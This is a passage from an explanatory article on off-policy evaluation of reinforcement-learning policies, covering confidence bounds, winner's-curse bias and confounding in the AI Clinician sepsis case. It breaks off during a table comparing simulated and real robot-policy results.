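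Plain agreement does nearly as well as the full method, so most of the method's success comes from having an expert to imitate. In a test on the two-part arm, accuracy levelled off near its maximum at only about 20 trajectories. In tests that mixed in a weaker policy's data, the rankings were acceptable when more than half of the data came from the expert and very good when more than 70% did.

However, the candidates in the table were snapshots of one policy at different stages of training. In the valley task's data-quality test, the "expert" was the most fully trained snapshot. Earlier snapshots would tend to perform worse and resemble it less, so similarity to the expert was almost certain to correlate with value. Candidates that get good results in different ways are a harder test.

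Ranking policies by their likeness to an expert also can't identify one that improves on the expert. If the clinic treated its present rule as expert behaviour, a policy that kept sending four texts for every call would rank first. The proposed policy of nine calls for every text would rank far lower, although, judging by the log, it would probably raise attendance. Da and colleagues recognise that there may be several good ways to act, and they sketch an extension that draws on more than one expert. This would help only with alternatives that some expert already uses.

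The method can also rank candidates on their worst cases, using the lowest 5% of the values drawn for θ. These values measure disagreement with the expert, not harm. If a policy departs from a doctor's choice once in a hundred decisions, θ falls by the same amount whether that departure is harmless or fatal.

### Why the top-ranked candidate is overrated

Even if every candidate's estimate is unbiased, the winner's estimate will be too high on average. Choosing the highest estimate favours policies that are good, but also policies whose errors happen to be positive. By definition, the chosen policy's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the policy that is truly best. Averaging over many possible logs gives

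$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\text{chosen})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\text{best})\big]=V(\text{best})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{chosen})\big]$$

The effect can be large. Suppose the clinic compares ten policies that would all achieve 60% attendance, and each estimate has a standard error of 9 points, the same as the clinic's weighted estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 74% on average. With 96 such policies, it will be about 82% on average.

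Estimates from the same log usually share part of their error, which reduces the problem because only the differences between the errors can make one candidate win by luck. If the errors of every pair of the ten policies have a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate averages about 67%.

Those differences are largest for policies that depart furthest from the logged behaviour, because few records are relevant to them. Suppose one policy would achieve 60% attendance and its estimate has a standard error of 2 points, while a more unusual policy would achieve 55% and its estimate has a standard error of 15 points. If the errors are independent, the worse policy gets the higher estimate about 37% of the time. In those cases its estimate averages 70%, so it looks like a large improvement.

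Estimating the winner's value from fresh records removes this bias. Tang and Wiens split their data into one part for training policies and another for ranking them. A hospital that also wanted to estimate the winner's value should keep a third part for this. When the log is small, each part contains little data. If the clinic used half of its 100 records to choose a policy and the other half to estimate its value, each half would have an effective sample size of only about 12.

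## Lower bounds on performance and the data they need

After choosing a candidate, the clinic must decide whether to release it. A cautious rule is to release it only if a lower confidence bound on its value is above the current policy's value. The candidate's true value exceeds this bound with a stated probability, such as 95%. If the current policy is worth 54%, a candidate with an estimate of 60% and a lower bound of 56% would replace it, but one with an estimate of 68% and a lower bound of 50% would not.

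If the clinic could collect many logs and compute a 95% bound from each, at most one bound in 20 would be above the candidate's true value. A candidate that is worse than the current policy therefore passes at most 5% of the time. However, an excellent policy can fail because the log is too small. The 5% accounts only for chance in which records ended up in the log. If the log is confounded, or next year's patients differ from last year's, the bound can be wrong far more often.

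### The clinic's hundred records

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for a log of any size, provided that the records are independent and the averaged quantity has known limits. Write X_i for record i's importance weight times its reward, b for the largest value X_i could take (the smallest is 0) and δ for the accepted chance of error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

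For the clinic, b is 4.5, the weight of a call. With 100 records and δ = 0.05, the inequality subtracts 0.55 from the estimate of 0.68, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.13. For the bound to exceed 0.54, the inequality could subtract at most 0.14, which would take about 1,550 records if the estimate stayed at 0.68.

The number of records needed grows with the square of b. In a live test of the new policy, every weight would be 1, so the formula would require only 77 patients. If each patient gets ten reminders and the reward is the share of appointments the patient keeps, b is 3.4 million and the formula requires nearly 900 trillion patients.

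### Cutting off the largest values

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound by subtracting from the sample average an amount proportional to the largest value that could occur, however unlikely. For the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories that Thomas and colleagues simulated, a single weighted reward could in principle reach 2.5 billion, although the average was only 0.191.

Their solution relies on the fact that reducing some of the numbers in an average can only reduce the average. They replace every weighted reward above a threshold c with c itself, so that Y_i = min(X_i, c). A lower bound on the average of these reduced figures is also a lower bound on the policy's value, and the largest possible figure is now c. When the same threshold applies to every record, the bound is

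$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where Ȳ is the average of the reduced figures and s_Y² is their variance. A high threshold increases the amounts subtracted, while a low one reduces Ȳ. In the mountain-car problem the best threshold was around 100, which makes the middle term less than 0.01.

The analyst has to fix the threshold without using the records that go into the bound. Otherwise, an analyst could try many thresholds and keep the one that chance favoured. Thomas and colleagues use one-twentieth of the log to predict which threshold will work best, then compute the bound from the rest. These are the 95% lower bounds for the mountain-car policy:

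| Method | What the subtracted amount depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off values | The chosen threshold and the spread of the reduced figures | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | The distribution of the data, including the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | The spread of the data, and the largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | The largest possible value divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

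The policy's value must lie between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds are useless. Anderson's inequality gives a fairly good bound, but it requires all the trajectories to come from the same behaviour policy.

Cutting off large values helps when a few could be very large. The clinic's log for a single reminder has no weight above 4.5, and with 100 records no threshold gives a bound as high as the 0.13 from Hoeffding's inequality. For problems with one decision, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses the empirical Bernstein inequality without a cut-off to decide when to deploy new models.

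If no reward is negative, missing coverage lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the rewards of untried actions drop out of the weighted average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that if rewards can be negative, the analyst must first shift and rescale them. Suppose a hospital scores death as −1 and survival as 1. Without rescaling, an untried treatment would contribute 0, as if half of its patients survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would still contribute 0, which is now the score if all of them died.

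Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on advertising, using a simulator they built from a large company's website data. At each of 20 decisions, a policy chose between two groups of advertisements. The current policy produced 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. The method needed data from 2 million visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. If clicks are roughly independent, a live test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with about 6,000 visitors. The company could collect data from 2 million visitors because its site had hundreds of thousands a day, but few hospitals or robotics laboratories could collect that much data.

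### Testing only one candidate

The 5% error rate applies to a single test. If the clinic tests 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than its current policy, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this by using one-fifth of the log to choose a candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

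The clinic could instead make each test stricter. Testing 20 candidates with an error rate of 0.25% each keeps the overall error rate at 5% or less. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this exactly doubles the number of records needed, to about 3,100.

Repeated checks during training raise the same problem. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) compute lower bounds from a held-out test set while an agent learns from the remaining data, and use them to decide when to deploy it. An analyst who checks after every round of training and stops at the first bound above the target has in effect tested many candidates. The number of candidates can grow quickly when a program writes the policies. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to generate inventory policies, replays them on past records and uses confidence intervals to help choose among them.

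### Approximate bounds

The clinic can get a much higher bound from a t-test, which is approximate. The test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve, which becomes roughly true as the log grows. The bound is the average, 0.68, minus 1.66 times the standard error of about 0.155, which gives 0.42.

Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty by resampling the log. The analyst draws 100 records at random from the clinic's 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the estimate. The analyst repeats this many times, typically 2,000. In the simplest version, the lower bound is the 5th percentile of the resulting estimates.

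| Method for the clinic's log | 95% lower bound | Records needed to clear 54% if the estimate stays at 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 13% | 1,550 |
| t-test | 42% | 330 |
| Bootstrap of the weighted importance sampling estimate | about 52% | about 120 |

None of these methods would let the clinic release the policy yet. They also treat the current policy's 54% as exact, although it comes from the same 100 records. To allow for this, the clinic can bound the improvement directly by averaging (w_i − 1)R_i over the records. The estimated improvement is 14 percentage points, but a t-test gives a lower bound of about −10 points, so the new policy could still be worse.

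*High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls methods like the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe" because their safety depends on one false but reasonable assumption. In its mountain-car experiments, the cut-off method needed 900 trajectories to find an improvement with the simplest way of choosing a candidate policy, while the bootstrap found one with as few as 50. Every method wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

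Thomas and colleagues also tested the bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%. The t-test's rate began lower and approached 5% as the samples grew, and the cut-off method made no errors in 100,000 trials. But these numbers varied much less, relative to their average, than the weights for long trajectories do. The mean of their squares is only 1.5 times the square of their mean, while the same ratio for the clinic's weights is about 4 for one reminder and 1.2 million for ten.

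The bootstrap can fail badly when few trajectories have nonzero weight. In the engine-maintenance log described earlier, only one of the 12 trajectories does. Each resample that contains this trajectory gives a weighted estimate of exactly 2.22, and the 35% of resamples without it give no estimate. The bootstrap therefore shows no uncertainty, although the true value is 2.05.

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that bootstrap intervals for prediction methods such as fitted Q-evaluation become correct as the log grows. The proof assumes that every situation and action the target policy would produce has at least some fixed minimum probability in the log. This condition almost never holds when situations or actions vary continuously, as a patient's blood pressure does. With any finite log, the intervals also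 tend to be too narrow.

Kostrikov and Nachum propose two remedies. One adds artificial noise to the rewards, which widens the intervals. The other pulls the model's predictions towards a preset guess where data are scarce. The second remedy makes the bootstrap valid under any data coverage, but the resulting interval is for a biased estimate of the policy's value.

### Bootstrapping with a model

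A model of the environment can reduce the amount of data the bootstrap needs. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) fit a model to each resampled log, run the target policy in it, and take the 5th percentile of the resulting values. Their second method bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimator. In two simulated tasks, these methods generally gave higher valid bounds than bootstrapped importance sampling did with the same amount of data. Their error rates were close to or below 5% unless the log was extremely small.

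The first method has no protection against a model of the wrong type. Hanna and colleagues deliberately used such a model in a task where an agent has to steer past cliffs, and the lower bound settled well below the true value however much data they added. An error in the opposite direction would be more dangerous, because the bound could settle above the true value and lead people to approve a bad policy. Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on the model's bias, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound.

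Their doubly robust method avoids this permanent error, but with small logs its estimates are biased towards the behaviour policy's value. If the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy, its lower bound may therefore be too high. Hanna and colleagues point out that this does little harm if the bound is used only to decide whether to replace the behaviour policy, because it should still be below that policy's value.

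They recommend the cut-off method when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data, and the doubly robust bootstrap when the model's quality is unknown. The model-only bootstrap may be the only option if nobody knows the behaviour policy.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, use a model to generate new logs instead of resampling the old one. The method is for problems with a limited number of situations and actions. It estimates the probability of each transition, simulates many logs of the original size under the behaviour policy, and evaluates the target policy on each. The spread of these estimates gives a confidence interval. Because the model needs only individual transitions, the method can use incomplete trajectories, such as the records of patients who changed clinics during treatment.

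Their proof guarantees the right error rate only as the log grows without limit. In one simulated problem with 100 trajectories, the 95% interval was 11% narrower than one from resampling whole trajectories, and it contained the true value about as often. The results were worse in a cliff-walking task where a fall costs 50 points and any other step costs 1. These are the results for nominal 95% intervals over 100 repetitions:

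| Logged trajectories | Resampled: contained the true value | Resampled: average width | Simulated: contained the true value | Simulated: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 944 | 72% | 687 |
| 100 | 99% | 67 | 86% | 96 |
| 200 | 94% | 5.6 | 88% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 93% | 3.5 | 95% | 3.5 |

With 50 trajectories, intervals from the simulated logs missed the true value 28% of the time, while those from the resampled logs usually contained it but were too wide to be useful. A likely reason for the misses is that a model fitted to a small log gives zero probability to any transition missing from that log, so that transition never appears in the simulated logs either.

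### Synthetic records and long trajectories

Some analysts add synthetic trajectories from a learned model to a small log. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows the danger of treating these as real data. In a sepsis simulation, adding them to an importance sampling estimate narrowed the 95% interval from a width of 1.58 to 0.008, but the new interval did not contain the true value.

DR-PPI splits the log in half and fits a model to one half. It runs the target policy in the model, then uses the reweighted rewards in the other half to correct the result. It repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. In repeated tests on four problems, its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

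The gain in precision was often small. On sepsis, DR-PPI's interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling, which used no synthetic data. On inventory control the two methods' intervals differed in width by 3%, and on a simulated robot and a set of hospital records the bootstrap's interval was slightly narrower. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever interval is narrower. But if an analyst computes two 95% intervals and then chooses between them, the chosen interval could miss the true value up to 10% of the time. DR-PPI's guarantee also holds only for large logs, and its correction still depends on importance weights.

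If an evaluator has only a few long trajectories, they may be able to treat distant parts of the same trajectory as almost separate evidence. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that their estimate's error shrinks as the total number of logged decisions grows, even if the number of trajectories stays fixed. They assume that only a few of the recorded variables affect the policy's future rewards, that their effects add together, and that the influence of past situations fades quickly.

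Tests of the method used logs of 20 to 50 simulated trajectories, each with 20 to 40 decisions. The method's bias stayed small even with 100 recorded variables, of which only four directly affected the reward. An earlier method's estimates were sometimes far off. In one setting of a pole-balancing task with a true value of 33.5, its typical error reached 358.

Zhao and colleagues note that longer trajectories can't make up for missing coverage. Their error bound shows how quickly the error falls as data accumulate, but it contains constants whose values are unknown, so the clinic couldn't use it to calculate a figure to compare with 54%.

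## Offline evaluation of treatment policies in medicine

A lower confidence bound does not protect against confounding. The clinic avoided confounding by choosing reminders at random, but in intensive care, doctors choose each treatment for a reason, and that reason often affects the outcome too. A long dispute over the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, is about whether an evaluator can correct for this confounding.

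### What the AI Clinician's developers claimed

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give and when. The AI Clinician recommends a dose of each every four hours.

Matthieu Komorowski and a team based mainly at Imperial College London published the system in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned every block to one of 750 states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, which gave 25 actions. The team estimated from the records how often each action led from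 one state to another, then calculated the policy that would do best in this fitted model. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

*AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton's announcement for Imperial, reported that the AI Clinician's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. No patient had received treatment on the system's advice. The evidence for better treatment was that weighted importance sampling gave its policy a higher value than the doctors' own, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system would have recommended.

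### Why a policy of no treatment can score well

The team repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimate, which tends to overestimate how well that policy performs. In most of those repetitions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019).

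An invented hospital shows how such a result can arise. It has 1,000 patients, and treatment helps all kinds of them:

| Illness | Patients | Share whom doctors treat | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 500 | 90% | 60% | 40% |

Of the 550 treated patients, 365 survive (66%). Of the 450 untreated patients, 380 survive (84%), because nearly all of them were only mildly ill. An analyst whose records don't show severity would estimate that treating nobody gives 84% survival, about ten points better than the doctors' 74.5%, when it would actually give 65%.

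If the records do show severity, importance sampling can correct the error. It counts each of the 50 untreated severe patients as ten patients and each of the 400 untreated mild patients as 1.25, which gives an estimate of 65%.

But with several decisions, the error can recur even when the records are complete. Suppose the doctors decide four times for each patient, with the same probabilities each time. About 205 of the mild patients will go untreated throughout, but only one severe patient in 10,000 will. There is a 95% chance that the hospital has no severe patient who went untreated throughout, and weighted importance sampling then estimates the survival of untreated patients from mild cases alone, at about 90%. A large enough log would solve this problem, but only if the analyst can see severity.

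The same thing happened with data from real patients in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a 2018 study by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues. Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, another of the AI Clinician's developers, were among the co-authors. The study tested a policy similar to the AI Clinician, trained on the same Boston database, rather than the AI Clinician itself. One weighted estimator ranked a no-treatment policy higher than the doctors' decisions, the learned policy and random treatment.

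Only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate was based on unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Training can go wrong for a related reason. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no such patients who went untreated, so an algorithm can assign a higher value to minimal treatment than to aggressive treatment, which has a poor record.

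### The developers' replies

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered Jeter's criticisms in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that when the estimator scores the no-treatment policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, so the score reflects the healthiest patients and can't be compared with the scores of other policies. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from this because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They said a strong bias towards untreated patients would make the system recommend no treatment most of the time.

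The explanation of the no-treatment score is convincing, but it also casts doubt on the AI Clinician's score, which came from the same estimator. A policy can differ greatly from no treatment and still mainly match the treatment given to patients who were healthier than average. A biased estimator would not necessarily have pushed the recommendations towards no treatment, because the team calculated each policy in the fitted model and used importance sampling only afterwards, to score the results.

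The team had also restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is a sensible safeguard against untried doses, but it still leaves few patients whose entire treatment matched the recommendations. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time, only one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment at 14 decisions in a row.

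To address doubts about the fitted model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, and the actual rate was 22.5%. However, a badly confounded model can pass this test. In the invented hospital, a model that ignores severity predicts 66% survival for treated patients and 84% for untreated ones. It predicts the doctors' overall survival rate exactly, but overestimates survival under a policy of treating nobody by 19 points.

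Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended nothing. The developers rightly replied that one patient and a different model are little evidence about the AI Clinician. They also called their system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Both sides wanted evidence from live patients before anyone relied on it.

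### Lower mortality when the doses match

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Mortality forms a U shape when plotted against the difference between the given and recommended doses, with its lowest point at zero.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three produced a U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small, so a large gap between the recommended and actual doses usually meant that the doctor had given a large dose, and doctors give large doses to the sickest patients.

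The graph also averaged each patient's gaps over the stay, so, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged, a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. They published a new version that added up the gaps regardless of direction. This stops opposite gaps from cancelling out, but it doesn't remove the confounding and may add to it, because gaps accumulate over longer stays.

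The team also found lower mortality when doses matched the recommended ones in a second database of 80,257 patients from other American hospitals. This is good evidence that the pattern was not specific to the Boston records, but weak evidence that the recommended doses caused the better survival, because doctors elsewhere also give more drugs to sicker patients.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston database but with no difference in the second. The developers replied that the Boston test set had only 3,417 patients, which made its graph noisy, and that clinical trials had not settled whether restricting fluids does harm.

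### What the records leave out

Repeated decisions make it harder to adjust for severity. A patient's blood pressure at noon influences both the noon dose and the chance of survival, so an analyst judging the noon dose must adjust for it. But the noon pressure is partly a result of the 8 a.m. dose, so an analyst who judges that earlier dose by comparing patients with equal noon pressure will miss any benefit it had through raising their pressure.

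Trajectory weights and fitted Q-evaluation avoid this mistake by adjusting each decision only for what came before it. Both still require the recorded situation to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm this, so clinicians must judge whether anything important is missing.

Sepsis records usually omit something that affected both the treatment and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true" and gives the doctor's overall impression of a patient as an example of what goes unrecorded.

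A factor missing from the data can also make treatment look more effective than it is. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes trained policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Families often decide with the doctor to stop intensive treatment, but the training data did not include those decisions. In such records, death follows soon after the drugs stop, and an algorithm can wrongly infer that stopping them caused the death. An evaluator therefore can't assume that confounding always makes less treatment look better.

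An analyst can lose even recorded information when condensing a patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy on them, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

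### Treatments and measurements in the same block

The four-hour blocks can put cause and effect in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses at 1 p.m., a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure soon recovers. Jeter and colleagues point out that the summary for noon to 4 p.m. may show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor. The state should describe the patient before the decision, but here it includes later measurements. A policy could learn from such blocks that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors, and an evaluation using the same blocks would contain the same error.

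Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise between the available data and the need to follow sudden changes. Shorter blocks may help, since Sun found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026) that blocks of one or two hours gave the best overall performance and stability in one of two training setups. But they also make trajectory weights less reliable, because each stay then contains more decisions. A 52-hour stay has 13 decisions with four-hour blocks and 52 with one-hour blocks.

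Regular time blocks also hide the irregular timing of hospital decisions. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examined the consequences in a simple navigation task and a simulator of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, both modified to vary the time between decisions. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a closely related simulation study, concluded that policies trained on evenly spaced decisions adapt poorly when the timing varies. Standard evaluation on records with the same even spacing could not detect the problem, but running the policies in the simulators revealed it.

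### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) shows that a doubtful gain can look convincing. Its author, Kihun Rhee of the South Korean company JLK, used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy under evaluation chooses among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The reward depends mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

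The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead of importance sampling. When the reward also penalised patients' early deterioration in hospital, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002.

Rhee suspected that the reward partly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. To remove this influence, he trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information that did not include treatment, and rewarded the policy for the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes. He adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The gains largely disappeared:

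| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, adjusted for baseline severity | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome at three months and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with both adjusted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Outcome at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| The same, adjusted for baseline severity | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

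Every policy starts with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based only on their condition at the start changes every policy's true value by the same amount. In a perfect evaluation, the gap between a given policy and the doctors would therefore stay the same. Its disappearance suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had credited the policy with differences in how ill the patients were to begin with. One possible reason is that the policy's recorded state left out some signs of severity, since it had 421 pieces of information while the prediction model used 743 pieces of baseline information.

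The one-year results are the cleaner test of this explanation because, at three months, the adjusted reward dropped the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery. Each reward also produced its own policy, so some of the change may reflect different treatment choices.

The estimates were also unstable. When Rhee adjusted the three-month outcome but not the deterioration penalty, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. The small p-value is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 15 cross-validation runs behind it used the same patients and so were not independent.

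Even at face value, the gain of 0.0101 was small. One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167 in the reward, so the gain was about 6% of a point. In an initial comparison using a common reward, five types of training algorithm had also shown no convincing improvement.

The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, but this is weak evidence that the result was sound. A value that high would normally suggest that only an implausibly strong confounder could be responsible, but Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, a method he calls non-standard. More precise data would therefore raise the E-value even if the treatment benefit were no larger.

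Rhee also compared the treatments directly in 32,583 patients and found no significant difference in how often strokes recurred. This result agrees with the adjusted estimates, though it concerns a different outcome.

The study is one person's analysis of one registry, whose hospitals already followed guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were already getting anticoagulants, so a new policy had little room to improve on existing care. The adjustment may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit. The results offer little evidence about longer sequences of treatment, such as those in sepsis, because 98.3% of the recorded features hardly changed between the two decisions.

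### From shadow mode to the bedside

An evaluator can check some of a policy's recommendations without estimating their outcomes. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four dangerous decisions. One was giving little or no fluid and no vasopressors to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times. The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times, and a version retrained with penalties for these decisions would have made one 18,929 times.

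Confounding can't distort these counts, because they describe recommendations and not outcomes, but it can affect what they mean. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of cases, often in patients who were otherwise relatively well, so some of those decisions may have been reasonable.

The same study's off-policy estimates are much harder to believe. They put the value of the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and that of the doctors at 0. If survival still earned 100 and death −100, these values imply that about one in 400 patients would die under the AI Clinician and half would die under the doctors. But in the 2018 study's Boston data, only 22.5% of the doctors' patients died.

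The next step was shadow mode, in which a system processes current patients' data but the staff treating them don't see its recommendations. Imperial College London planned to do this at two groups of British hospitals in a study called *AI Clinician XP1*, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The registration, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of 15 patients and repeats the developers' estimate that the system could reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms.

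A shadow test can show whether the software works with live hospital records and whether its advice, learned from Boston patients treated between 2001 and 2012, looks sensible for British patients today. It can't show whether following the advice would save lives, because every patient still gets the treatment their doctor chose. Their outcomes add to the logged data, with the same risk of confounding.

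Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the shadow test, in which off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data, as complete. XP2 was meant to find out, before a large randomised trial, whether running the system in real time at the bedside was practical. It was to take place in four intensive-care units with 64 participants, including patients and doctors. A copy of the registry entry gives a planned completion date of June 2023, but the entry was last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown and includes no results.

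Doctors decide at the bedside whether to follow the system's advice, so the policy patients experience combines the doctor's decisions with the system's recommendations. The 2018 estimate was for the system's policy alone. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit, notes that there is no agreed right dose in sepsis to check a recommendation against. Doctors have to distinguish advice that is unusual but better from advice that is harmful. If they reject all unfamiliar advice, patients will lose any benefit that depends on departing from normal practice.

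A randomised trial would measure the effect of this combined policy without confounding. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. Eight improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised a patient's deterioration, but only two reduced mortality. Those two tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system, which alert staff to danger but let them choose the treatment.

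## Testing in simulators and on replayed conversations

Robotics laboratories can test a new policy on a simulated robot, and AI companies can test a new language model on conversations that people had with its predecessor. But no hospital has a faithful simulation of a sepsis patient on which to try a new dose.

A simulator takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation, so it can show the consequences of actions that nobody took, which a log cannot. With a simulator of its patients, the clinic could simulate phoning each patient ten times in a row, a sequence its log almost never contains. It would not need importance weights, because the new policy would generate every simulated record.

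However, a simulator returns a result for any action, including those it models badly, and running it more often doesn't correct its errors. If the simulated patients never tire of phone calls, simulating a million of them would give the clinic a very precise but wrong estimate of the attendance rate.

### Simulated robots

Engineers usually build robot simulators from the laws of mechanics and computer graphics. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* identifies two main obstacles to judging policies in them. The simulated arm may respond differently from the real arm to the same command, and the simulated camera images may look different from real ones. Either mismatch can make a good policy fail in simulation or a bad one succeed.

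The same paper introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy common laboratory setups. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER scenes with a real robot arm, using six publicly available policies that made 50 attempts at each task. These are some of the results:

| Task | Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | MiniVLA | 30 | 32 |
| Close a drawer | OpenVLA | 2 | 46 |
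| Close a drawer | SuSIE | 41 | 13 |
| Move a toy eggplant to a basket | Open π0 | 45 | 7 |
| Move a toy eggplant to a sink | Open π0 | 6 | 47 |

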